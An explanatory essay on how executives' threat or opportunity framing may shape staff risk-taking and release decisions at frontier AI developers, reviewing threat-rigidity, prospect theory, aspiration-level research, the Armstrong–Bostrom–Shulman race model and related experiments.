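# Threat framing, opportunity framing and risk-taking at frontier AI developers

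## What it means to frame uncertainty as a threat or an opportunity

Threat framing presents an uncertain situation to the people who must act on it as a danger to avoid, while opportunity framing presents it as a chance to seize. Management researchers began using this distinction in the 1980s to explain why firms respond differently to the same event. It matters at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the same few executives speak to the staff who look for hazards and decide when to release a model.

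Suppose such a company has a model nearly ready for release. The safety tests are about two-thirds complete, and no result so far would justify stopping. A rival will probably release a comparable model within two weeks. The chief executive writes to all staff. In one version of the message, the model is the best thing the company has ever made, hospitals and schools are waiting for it, and the remaining work is a chance to get it right. In another, the company has two weeks before a competitor takes its customers, and everyone should ask what is still delaying the release.

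Both versions involve the same model, unfinished tests and rival. They differ only in their frame, the way they describe the issue to people. Monday's message may affect whether an engineer who sees a strange test result on Tuesday takes it for a fault in the test or a warning, and whether she mentions it. It may also affect whether colleagues who want more time for testing get it. Whether the wording has such effects is an empirical question, and even their direction is in dispute.

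### Three attributes

Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson set out the usual definitions in a 1987 paper, *Categorizing Strategic Issues*. A threat is an issue that people see as negative, likely to bring loss, and largely outside their control. An opportunity is one they see as positive, likely to bring gain, and largely within their control. Managing Research Library's *threat perception* entry quotes a 2005 version of the threat definition by the management scholar Clark Gilbert, who kept all three attributes and added "a deep sense of vulnerability".

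The attributes often occur together, but they don't have to. A tester may find that the model gives dangerous instructions when asked in a rare language, and know she can fix this in ten days. Her finding is bad news and loses the company time, but the problem is well within her control, so it is not quite a threat in Dutton and Jackson's sense.

Srivastava (2015), in *Threat, Opportunity, and Network Interaction in Organizations*, varied two of the attributes independently, potential gain or loss and control over the outcome. Participants listened to a voicemail in which an actor playing their chief executive announced either a "restructuring" or a "new growth plan", then read what a trusted colleague had heard. In the loss versions, a new manager might be placed between them and the head of their unit, which would lower their status and probably their pay. In the gain versions, they were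 candidates to lead a new unit. Some participants read that they could still influence the outcome, and others that they probably could not. Srivastava then asked whom they would discuss the situation with.

People named more colleagues they would contact when the situation involved a loss than when it involved a gain. Among 158 senior leaders of a health care company, the statistical model predicted 4.7 contacts inside the organization under loss and 3.6 under gain. Among 129 employees of various other workplaces, it predicted 3.4 and 2.4. Limited control made almost no difference on average because it led people who believe they shape their own fortunes to name more colleagues, and people who attribute more to luck or to others to name fewer. Since loss and limited control had different effects, it is useful to identify which attribute a message changes. The experiment is weaker evidence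 about framing in the strict sense, because the colleague's news concerned different events, a demotion or a promotion, rather than one event described in two ways.

Gain–loss framing is narrower than threat–opportunity framing, though psychologists have studied it far more. It changes only the reference point and keeps the outcomes identical. For example, "if we wait, we keep 60 of our 100 largest customers" describes the same outcome as "if we wait, we lose 40 of them". A listener can't tell from either sentence whether the company can do anything about the loss. An executive can also mix the two kinds of framing, for instance by announcing "an opportunity to stop losing customers".

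Threat and opportunity are separate scales, so one issue can rate high on both. According to *Strategic Issues*, a systematic review of 77 papers, Jackson and Dutton found in 1988 that managers apply different rules when calling an issue a threat than when calling it an opportunity. They also found that managers were quicker to pick up information that fitted a threat, a tendency they called threat bias.

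It is less clear how far managers think in these terms without prompting. Of the 66 papers in the review that came out after Dutton and Jackson's, 38 use the scheme. But when Smith asked managers to define the problems in accounts of organizations, for a study published in 1995, the word "opportunity" appeared only seven times in their 1,376 definitions, and "threat" never appeared. (Managers asked about problems are unlikely to mention opportunities, but they could easily have mentioned threats.) Gioia and Thomas found that the top teams of universities sorted issues into "strategic" and "political" ones. A likely explanation in *Strategic Issues* is that many experimenters gave participants the two labels and then measured their effects, though the participants might never have chosen those labels themselves.

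A count of the words "threat" and "opportunity" in an executive's memo will miss much of the framing. It is better to check whether the writer presents the issue as bad, as costly, and as something that is happening to the company.

### The object of the frame

Every frame has an object, which is the thing someone calls a threat or an opportunity. At an AI developer, two objects are nearly always relevant: the technology itself and the company's position against its rivals. A speaker can frame either one as a threat or an opportunity, as in these invented messages.

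| Object | Framed as an opportunity | Framed as a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **The technology** | "This model could help every hospital laboratory in the country. Let's show what it can do." | "This model could help someone do serious harm, and we don't yet know how much. Assume an odd result is real until you can explain it." |
| **The competitive position** | "We're ahead. That gives us the chance to set the standard for how everyone tests these models." | "They launch in two weeks. If they get there first, our customers will leave and we won't get them back." |

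An executive can use two cells of the table in one sentence: "This model could transform medicine, and if we come second, other people will decide how the world uses it." The first half presents the technology as a gain within the company's reach, and the second presents the competitive position as a loss that depends on when a competitor launches. The executive's framing therefore can't be classified as simply a threat frame or an opportunity frame.

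Framing uncertainty as a threat can lead staff to opposite actions, depending on what they see as the threat. Staff who see their own model as the threat have a reason to finish testing it, while those who see a rival's launch as the threat have a reason to cut the tests short. A general finding that threatened firms become cautious, or reckless, is therefore of little use for understanding an AI developer unless we know what threatened those firms. In management research, the threat usually came from outside the firm. Srivastava gives new competitors, coming regulation and technological shifts as typical examples. Results about such threats do not automatically apply to the hazards of a firm's own product.

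### Who does what inside a frontier AI developer

Executives set the strategy, speak for the company and make or approve the largest decisions. A board of directors oversees them. Research groups train the models, and product groups turn them into paid services. Safety teams work mainly to find, measure or reduce the harm that the models could do. Their work informs the safety framework, the developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The release decision is the choice to deploy, delay, restrict or withdraw a model, whether for use inside the company or by the public.

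Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must explicitly approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' models pose anyway.

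Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document that applies parts of it to legal requirements. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they secured a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions.

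In both companies, then, hazard specialists advise decision-makers who are also responsible for the company's commercial success. The rules ensure that someone will hear the advice but don't specify how much weight it will get, which could depend partly on how an executive sees the situation.

Anthropic's rules also depend on its competitive position. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model capable enough to automate AI research, it promises to delay such a model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all the relevant competitors have strong protections of their own. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not commit to one. Its stated reason is that a developer who stops alone may leave the least careful companies to set the pace. Under such a policy, whether executives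 see a comfortable lead or a rival close behind affects what the company has to do, regardless of their mood.

Boards, too, can shift between reducing threats and pursuing opportunities from one decision to the next. For *Reconciling risk as threat and opportunity*, Bryce, Ashby and Ring (2024) interviewed 30 people with boardroom experience, mostly directors, whose roles spanned 62 organizations. Directors focused mainly on reducing threats when decisions followed formal, documented procedures, and had more room to pursue opportunities when decisions rested on looser judgement.

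### From a message to a release decision

The way an executive frames a situation for staff can affect a release only through what other people then do. The message can change how staff classify a problem, which can change whether they report it. That can affect how much influence the safety team has, and in turn the release decision. Different kinds of evidence bear on each step.

In one of the engineer's forty runs, the model got around a restriction that should have held. She first has to decide whether this was a bug in the test, a harmless oddity, or a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm and did not, partly by luck. Experiments suit this link well, since a researcher can give randomly chosen people different descriptions and compare their judgements. People in the same firm also differ in how readily they see threats or opportunities. Barreto and Patient (2013) found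 that managers paid more attention to the opportunity side of an outside shock, and less to its threat side, if they were further from the point where it hit their firm or more confident in the firm's ability to cope. If something similar holds at an AI developer, product managers will be readier to see good news in a memo than the testers who watched the run.

Next, she has to tell someone who can act on it. Risk reporting in this sense is a personal risk, because colleagues may see her as a troublemaker. Pahng and Kang (2023), in *Voice vs. silence*, describe two theories that conflict over how a threat affects her willingness to take that risk. Prospect theory, on which people facing losses take more risks, implies that she will speak up. The threat-rigidity thesis, on which threatened people fall back on habit, implies that she will keep quiet. Pahng and Kang propose, but did not test,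 that fear makes people more likely to stay silent and hope makes them more likely to speak up.

Srivastava's results suggest that framing may affect junior employees more than managers. In his second study, employees below management level would have consulted 3.5 colleagues under loss and 2.2 under gain, while managers would have consulted 2.9 in either case. His first study found a much wider gap among junior staff, but only about eleven of its participants were junior. Talking to colleagues about one's own career is also different from telling a superior that the product may be dangerous. Closer evidence comes from experiments in which participants can flag a fault, and from disaster investigations, which reconstruct who knew what and whom they told. The listener's attitude matters too, since Dutton and colleagues found in 1997 that middle managers consider whether top management is willing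 to listen before they raise an issue.

Suppose she reports it, and the safety team asks for ten more days. The team's influence depends partly on who takes part in the discussion. Dutton and Jackson argued that the label on an issue affects how many top executives join in deciding it. *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*, by Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner, starts from that idea. Studies of firms under pressure can show whether decisions move to more senior managers and whose advice is left out. For AI developers, the evidence consists of staff accounts, resignations, reorganizations and the companies' governance documents.

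Release decisions leave the best public record: launch dates, published test results, delays and withdrawals. But they are also the decisions for which it is hardest to establish whether framing had any effect. A rival's launch can lead an executive both to write an alarmed memo and to bring a release forward, even if the memo had no influence on the timing. Or the executive may have already decided to release and then chosen words to match. Experiments avoid both problems by assigning messages at random, but their participants are not deciding whether to release a real model while facing a competitor.

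The same news can also affect engineers and executives in opposite ways. A rival's launch might make the engineer quicker to discuss the odd result with her colleagues, but make the executives less willing to wait for an explanation.

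## Theories that disagree about what a threat does to risk-taking

When a chief executive tells staff that the company is in danger, threat-rigidity theory implies that they will fall back on familiar routines, while prospect theory implies that they will take more risks. Management scholars have tried for more than thirty years to reconcile the two. Part of the difficulty is that "threat" and "risk" mean different things in each theory. A game theory model, which does not assume that wording has any effect, also explains why AI developers might skimp on safety.

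### Threat-rigidity

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity thesis in 1981. They used "threat" to mean an external event or circumstance in which people see harm coming to their vital interests (as summarized by Amabile and Conti, 1999), so losing one contract would rarely qualify. They argued that under such a threat people take in less information, from fewer sources, and control passes to fewer people, usually more senior ones. Both changes push people toward the response they have practised most.

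The argument covers individuals, groups and organizations. An individual under threat notices the most obvious signals, neglects the rest, and interprets what she sees to fit what she already expected. The engineer in the earlier example got one strange result in forty runs. If strange results have usually come from faults in the test, a threatening message should make her quicker to assume this one did too.

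In a group, the effect depends on where members think the threat comes from and whether they expect to beat it. If they blame outsiders and expect to win, they unite, rally behind their leader, press one another to agree, ignore unusual solutions and play down dissent. If they blame their own failings or expect to lose, unity breaks down, the leader loses support, people disagree openly and control loosens. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper for people who work with teams, describes this reversal as the part readers usually forget.

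"They launch in two weeks, and we can beat them" is therefore close to an ideal message for producing unity and silence. "Our safeguards failed and we don't know why" should bring more argument, because the threat comes from the company's own work. But an executive could also attribute the same hazard to criminals who misuse the model, which would make it an external threat again. The size of the threat matters too. Ma, Ge and Wang (2021), in *Top Management Team Intrapersonal Functional Diversity and Adaptive Firm Performance*, reason that few top teams have ever overcome a severe threat, so their confidence, and with it their support for the leader, will probably fall as the threat grows. An executive who exaggerates a rival's lead to unite the company may therefore increase conflict within it.

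Staw and his colleagues also used the group argument to question Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, which holds that close-knit groups make bad decisions because their members stop challenging one another. Psych Safety points out that every case Janis based his theory on involved an external threat, so the threat may have caused the bad decisions rather than the closeness. The 1981 paper cites an experiment in which making groups more cohesive did not harm their decisions in the way Janis expected.

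In a threatened organization, messages overload the usual channels and leaders rely on what they already know. They centralize authority, add formal rules and cut costs. At an AI developer, fewer people would then make the release decision, and the safety team would find it harder to get its ten extra days unless tests of that length were already routine.

Rigidity can lead to caution or risk-taking, depending on a company's habits. Threatened staff will finish every test if that is what they usually do, but they will ship on the announced date if that is the habit. Staw and his colleagues thought that falling back on habit will probably work when conditions change gradually, but makes the danger worse when they change so radically that the old lessons no longer apply. For example, last year's tests may work well for a model that differs little from its predecessor, but may miss the main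 hazard in a model with an ability that no earlier one had. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) note that "threat-rigidity" has since become a mostly negative term, which its inventors did not intend.

The evidence for the thesis was limited from the start. Its authors used only existing studies. Most of the research on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s, and different fields had meant somewhat different things by "threat" and "control", which the authors said made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Later work has not resolved these problems. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of research and found that the theory was popular, but that scholars had developed it little and often applied it without keeping to its assumptions. They ask researchers to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigid responses.

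### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979. On their account, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size. With the figures that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value *v* of an outcome *x* is:

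- for a gain, *v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88
- for a loss, *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88

A person is offered a choice between a sure 100 and an even chance of 200 or nothing. The average payout is 100 either way. The sure 100 has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. Winning 200 has a value of about 105.9, so an even chance of it has a value of half that, 52.95, and she takes the sure sum. If both options are losses instead, a sure loss of 100 has a value of −129.5 and an even chance of losing 200 has a value of −119.1, so she gambles because the gamble is less bad.

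The exponent alone produces this reversal. Losing 200 feels less than twice as bad as losing 100, and winning 200 feels less than twice as good as winning 100. The multiplier of 2.25 scales both losses equally, so it cannot change their order. The multiplier matters when a single choice mixes gains and losses. By this formula, a person would refuse a 50-50 bet in which she could lose 100 unless she could also win about 251.

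An executive could cause the same reversal through wording alone. Imagine a developer with 200 business customers. If it finishes the safety tests, it will lose exactly 100 of them. If it releases now, it has an even chance of keeping or losing all 200, because the model might fail in public. Staff prefer to finish when told "If we finish the tests, we'll have 100 customers for certain," which prompts them to count up from zero. They prefer to release when told "If we finish the tests, we'll lose 100 customers for certain," because they then count down from 200.

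The effect is modest, though. Under the formula, an even chance of 200 has the same value as a sure 91, so the wording changes the decision in this example only if finishing the tests would keep between 91 and 109 customers.

These sums leave out prospect theory's probability weights, which reflect people's tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. According to *Rediscovering Risk*, researchers have often put the crossover between 30 and 40 percent. An even chance lies above it, so the weights would strengthen both preferences in the example. For a small chance of an enormous loss, the weights push people toward caution instead, because those who exaggerate the chance will give up a lot to avoid it. A warning about a rare catastrophe could therefore make staff more careful even though it describes a loss.

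In prospect theory, taking a risk means choosing the option with the wider spread of outcomes, which may not be the more dangerous one. Suppose an early release would sell well whatever the tests might have shown, while further testing could find nothing or lead to months of repairs. Testing is then the gamble, so the theory predicts that a message about losses will encourage it. Only the losses that decision-makers have in mind enter the formula, and these may not include harm to strangers. A loss is also not quite the same as a threat. Highhouse and Yüce examined whether people facing a loss see the gamble itself as an opportunity.

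### Aspiration levels and survival

Managers don't weigh outcomes by their probabilities the way this arithmetic requires. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), March and Shapira reported that managers give little attention to probability estimates and a lot to whether they are meeting critical performance targets. Managers also distinguish sharply between taking risks, which they consider part of the job, and gambling.

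In research on firms, the reference point is usually the aspiration level, the result that an organization counts as success. Audia and Greve (2006) explain in *Less Likely to Fail* that firms derive this level from their own past results or those of comparable firms. On the traditional view, a firm that misses its aspiration level takes more risks to close the gap. March and Shapira (1987, 1992) added another reference point, the level of performance at which the organization fails. Managers below target who focus on the target see a gap they can repair, and they take more risks as it widens. If they focus on survival instead, they see each further decline as a step closer to failure and take fewer risks.

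Audia and Greve suggest that managers focus on whichever is nearer, their performance target or the point at which the firm would fail, and that a large stock of resources keeps the failure point far away. They tested this on 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, treating factory expansion as the risky choice because a shipyard is hard to sell if demand falls. When results fell further below target, small firms took fewer risks, while large firms either didn't change or took more. Audia and Greve had found only six earlier studies of how firms behave below target. Four pointed to more risk-taking and two to less, so an account that allows for both is appealing. But they inferred what managers were focusing on from the size of the firm.

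*Aspirations or survival* reports four studies that deal with attention more directly. Participants who focused on an aspiration level chose the risky option more often when they were below that level than when above it. The pattern reversed among those who focused on survival. When resources were scarce, focusing on the aspiration level led to more risk-taking than focusing on survival, and the difference grew as resources shrank.

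This makes an executive's wording important, because it can direct attention to either the target or survival. "We're second on every benchmark" is about the target, and "we have cash until June" is about survival. The worrying case is a company short of money whose chief executive talks only about overtaking the leader. The choice of target also matters. If the target is to be first, a rival's launch immediately puts the company below its aspiration level, however well its own products are selling.

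A focus on survival may lead to more testing or less, depending on what executives think threatens the company. Those who think a public disaster would destroy it have a reason to wait, but those who think a late release would bankrupt it may regard an early release as the safe choice.

### Attempts to reconcile the accounts

In 1992, Sim Sitkin and Amy Pablo pointed out that prospect theory and threat-rigidity contradict each other. They proposed that a frame affects behaviour indirectly, by changing risk perception, or how risky someone judges the situation to be. The person's decision also depends on their risk propensity, a general tendency to take or avoid risks that is partly shaped by past results. Two people can therefore respond to the same warning in opposite ways. An executive whose earlier rushed releases all turned out well will probably be more willing to rush the next one than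 a colleague who had to withdraw a product.

George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (2006), looked for the answer in the threat itself. Dutton and Jackson had given threats three attributes, but later measurements supported only two dimensions, the loss of resources and the loss of control. The two are only moderately correlated, at between 0.50 and 0.56, so managers sometimes see one without the other. Prospect theory grew out of choices about money and lives with stated odds. The studies behind threat-rigidity involved chaotic situations that people could not control and whose odds nobody knew. George and colleagues concluded that each theory is right about its own kind of threat:

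| What decision-makers expect | Resources | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **A loss** | Riskier, unconventional action | Safer, conventional action |
| **A gain** | Safer, conventional action | Riskier, unconventional action |

Their examples come from organizations whose legitimacy was in question. When the University of Wisconsin System was losing state funding, it abandoned its usual budgeting practice and began justifying its requests with written narratives. By contrast, pharmacists whose professional independence was under attack kept closely to behaviour their profession approved of.

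"Risky" here means departing from what respected peers do. If every leading AI company releases models quickly, a quick release is the conventional choice, and stopping for an extra month of tests would be the risky one. On this account, executives who feel they are losing control will copy their peers, so that fear could speed up releases in a hurried industry and slow them down in a careful one.

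Executives may not know which kind of threat they face. George and colleagues expect these executives to respond to both kinds at once and keep the responses separate, for instance by making a symbolic change to satisfy outsiders while their actual practice moves in a different direction. George and colleagues also concede that under extreme loss and uncertainty, the predictions of prospect theory come to resemble those of threat-rigidity. A company that believes its existence is at stake may face those conditions.

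The proposal came with illustrations from published cases but no test. Chattopadhyay and two colleagues had already separated the dimensions in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001). They found that threats had the effects the literature predicted but opportunities did not, which leaves the bottom row of the table in doubt. In his study of newspapers, Gilbert found that the same threat could lead a firm to spend more freely and follow its routines more rigidly.

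A more recent experiment also fits the proposal badly. *Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025) asked 95 Scandinavian managers whether they would change their business model in scenarios with monetary gains and losses. Money is a resource, so the managers should have taken more risks to avoid losses. Instead, they took more risks in the gain scenarios, as threat-rigidity implies. The result is not decisive, because in the least risky scenario changing the business model had an expected gain of 80, while keeping it guaranteed a gain of 50. A manager could have chosen the change for its higher expected return, without seeking risk.

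### A race in which wording plays no part

All these accounts assume that decision-makers respond to how a situation looks to them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed that teams of perfectly calculating developers could also end up taking great risks. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
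| *n* | The number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ |
| µ | The importance of capability compared with skimping on safety |
| *s* | The level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1 |

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for weaker capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. When enmity (*e*) is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

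If all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's level is *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. With a lead Δ of 0.3 and an enmity *e* of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

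In this model, more enmity always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. Surprisingly, more information can increase it too. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero without this information and to 42 percent with it.

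The teams in the model act on what they believe about their rivals, and an executive can change those beliefs, although nothing in the model depends on how anyone describes the race. If a message convinces the staff of the leader with the 0.3 lead that their lead is only 0.15, the calculated safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If it instead convinces them that the rival would hate losing as much as a disaster, enmity rises to 1 and safety falls to 0.3. Either message would lower safety even among people with no psychological bias, whether or not it is true.

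Messages about the technology can also affect enmity, because it depends on how the three outcomes compare. Suppose a team values its own success at 10, a rival's at 4 and a disaster at 0. The gap between its own success and a rival's is 6 of the 10 points between the best outcome and the worst, so enmity is 0.6. If the team comes to believe that a disaster would be worth −10, the full range grows to 20 points and enmity falls to 0.3. A lead of 0.3 is then enough for complete safety.

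Praise for the technology can raise or lower safety. If staff come to value their own company's success at 20 and still value a rival's at 4, enmity rises to 0.8 and safety falls to about 0.38. But if they believe that patients would benefit equally whoever built the technology, both values rise by 10, enmity falls to 0.3, and safety is complete again. These figures assume that all the teams change their minds together, since they share one level of enmity in the model. If only the leading company became more worried, it would still have to consider what a less worried rival might do.

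*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives less reason to expect warnings about the technology to help. In its model of the race, a catastrophe harms both sides, so the harm cancels out when each side compares moving first with waiting, and fear that the rival will move first dominates the decision. The harm cancels out less easily if a company believes its own precautions change the chance of a catastrophe, as they do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

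People in a simplified race seem to watch their rivals closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved them forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

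The researchers had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that those with more appetite for risk would choose less safely. The data supported neither prediction. In exploratory analyses covering 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Participants who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, though the statistical support for this depended on which other variables the model included. If developers behave similarly, telling them that a rival is skipping its tests may be more dangerous than telling them that it is ahead. But the participants risked only their own winnings, and their choices could not harm anyone outside the game.

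Such a message may also be self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### What each account predicts

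The table applies the accounts to the developer whose safety tests are two-thirds complete. "More risk" means releasing the model before the tests are finished. Only the race model was originally about AI, so every other row extends a theory developed for ordinary firms or simple gambles. Under both prospect theory and the race model, an alarmed message about a rival makes an early release likely. Prospect theory's explanation is that people dislike a sure loss, while the race model's is that they have updated their view of the competition. An early release would therefore not show which theory was right.

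| Account | Executive stresses opportunity | Executive stresses danger from the technology | Executive stresses danger from a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat-rigidity** | Staff look beyond their routines and may take more risk. | If staff blame the company's own work or doubt they can fix it, they dissent more and control loosens. | If staff expect to win, they unite, defer to leaders and follow habit. If they expect to lose, they dissent more. |
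| **Prospect theory** | Staff see gains and prefer the surer option. | Staff see losses and gamble to avoid a sure one, unless they exaggerate a small chance of catastrophe. | Staff see losses. They take more risk if waiting looks like a sure loss of customers. |
| **Aspiration levels** | More risk if the message sets a target the company hasn't reached. | Less risk if staff think an accident could destroy the company. | More risk if staff think about catching up. If they think about survival, they choose whatever seems least likely to ruin the company. |
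| **Resources and control** | A chance to gain resources favours conventional action. A chance to gain control favours unconventional action. | If staff feel they are losing control, they copy the rest of the industry, whether it is careful or hurried. | Fear of losing revenue favours unconventional action. Fear of losing control favours copying rivals. |
| **Race model** | More risk if the benefit depends on this company winning, and less if any company's success would bring it. | Less risk, especially if rivals share the worry. | More risk, because the rival seems closer or more hostile. |

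## Experiments that describe one choice as a threat or an opportunity

Most experiments that randomly vary how a choice is described compare gain wording with loss wording. The few that compare opportunity wording with threat wording suggest that opportunity wording makes people more willing to gamble, particularly when they already expect a loss.

### How managers recognize a threat

Dutton and Jackson first defined threat and opportunity from theory, then tested whether managers used the words that way. *Discerning Threats and Opportunities* (1988) reports two studies. In one, general managers and strategic planners showed which characteristics of an issue they associated with each word. The three attributes in the definitions separated the concepts best. Among the other characteristics, "major issue" fitted both concepts, while "a crisis" was distinctive of only one, according to Gooding's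 *Structuring Strategic Problems* (1989). This asymmetry led Jackson and Dutton to treat threat and opportunity as separate scales.

For the other study, Jackson and Dutton wrote eight short scenarios about business issues and gave them to MBA alumni. Some versions contained information typical of a threat or of an opportunity, and others contained ambiguous information. The alumni mostly labelled the issues as the theory predicted, but they responded more strongly to threat characteristics than to opportunity characteristics, which is the threat bias mentioned earlier. The information also had more effect in some scenarios than in others. Jackson and Dutton could not say why, because their design did not separate the effect of a scenario's subject from the effect of its place in the sequence.

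If the bias holds at an AI developer, staff will not see a memo with equal amounts of good and bad news as balanced. If they read that the model could transform medicine but that the company might come second, they may remember mainly the risk of coming second. But the alumni only labelled issues and did not choose between a safe option and a risky one, so the study explains how a frame arises but not how it affects risk-taking.

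Gooding then studied 180 managers from 98 firms that supplied the car industry. He compared their task to identifying a white bird that is swimming with its neck under water. An observer who decides it is a swan or a duck fills in the hidden details to match. Managers likewise fill the gaps in an unclear business situation with whatever usually goes with an opportunity or a threat. Gooding gave them an account of a company in several parts. Some of the information clearly suggested one frame, and some could support more than one.

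The managers' frames depended on the information they read, above all on whether it pointed to a probable gain or loss. The frames that came most readily to a manager's mind were unrelated to the one she used, although Gooding had expected managers to fall back on their habitual frame when the information was unclear. When he then gave them new information that conflicted with their first impression, they were more likely to change their minds and reinterpret what they had read earlier if the earlier information had been ambiguous. Their frames also helped explain which corporate strategies they recommended.

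That last result is weaker than it looks because Gooding assigned the information at random, but not the frames, so something else about a manager could have influenced both her frame and her recommendation. The results on ambiguity are more useful here. They suggest that an executive's description should matter most for ambiguous evidence like the engineer's one odd result in forty runs, which could be a bug or a warning. They also suggest that a description of ambiguous evidence is easier to overturn later. If the first thirty-nine runs had looked clearly safe, she would probably be slower to reconsider them.

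### Opportunity wording and the decision to gamble

In *Perspectives, Perceptions, and Risk-Taking Behavior*, Highhouse and Yüce (1996) tested how describing a choice as a threat or an opportunity affects risk-taking. Their experiments had 244 participants and 84 management students. People took more risk when the wording presented an opportunity rather than a threat, which is consistent with the threat-rigidity literature. They also took more risk on a problem about losses than on one about gains, as prospect theory predicts. These two results contradict each other if a loss is a threat.

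They are compatible because gain and loss describe the outcomes, while threat and opportunity can describe one of the options. For example, a developer may have to choose between a sure loss of 100 of its 200 customers and an early release that could keep or lose them all. Staff who compare the outcomes with the current 200 customers think in terms of losses, but they can still regard the release as an opportunity because only it could save every customer. For staff who compare the outcomes with having no customers, the release threatens the 100 they would otherwise be sure to keep.

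An executive can therefore use one sentence to encourage staff to gamble in two ways: "We're going to lose half our customers, and releasing now is our chance to keep them." The first half describes a loss, and the second presents the risky option as a chance to avoid it. Warning that an early release could drive away every customer would instead present the gamble itself as the threat, and Highhouse and Yüce's results suggest this would make staff more cautious.

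Xie and Wang (2003), in *Risk Perception and Risky Choice*, gave 142 students a memo about a joint venture and asked them to choose between a sure result and a gamble. The experiment varied whether the memo concerned gains or losses and whether it described the situation as an opportunity or a threat. The table gives the number who gambled. The counts are reconstructed from the published percentages and add up to 142.

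| Version of the memo | Opportunity wording | Threat wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Losses** | 22 of 37 (59.5%) | 11 of 36 (30.6%) |
| **Gains** | 25 of 36 (69.4%) | 23 of 33 (69.7%) |

Compared with threat wording, opportunity wording almost doubled the share who gambled among students who read about losses, but made no difference among those who read about gains. In the two groups combined, 64 percent gambled under opportunity wording and 49 percent under threat wording, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

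The gap of 29 percentage points in the loss version is unlikely to be due to chance. If wording had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur in about 2 percent of such experiments. But the experiment had only 73 students, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 51 points. The evidence that wording matters more for losses than for gains is also weaker than it appears from the table, because the difference between the two gaps falls just short of statistical significance. A larger experiment might find some effect of wording on gains.

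Only 45 percent of the students gambled in the loss version, against 70 percent in the gain version. This also appears to contradict prospect theory, but it may show only that many students noticed that the gamble in the loss version was a bad bet. It lost 18 percent on average, while the alternative was a sure loss of 14 percent. Someone who cared only about the average outcome would have refused the gamble. So would someone who followed prospect theory's formula without its probability weights, unless the gamble could lose more than 100 percent.

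This flaw doesn't affect the comparison within the loss version, because both groups of students faced the same numbers. If anything, it makes the result more worrying, because most students accepted a gamble that was worse on average than the sure loss when the choice was described as an opportunity, and most declined it when the choice was described as a threat.

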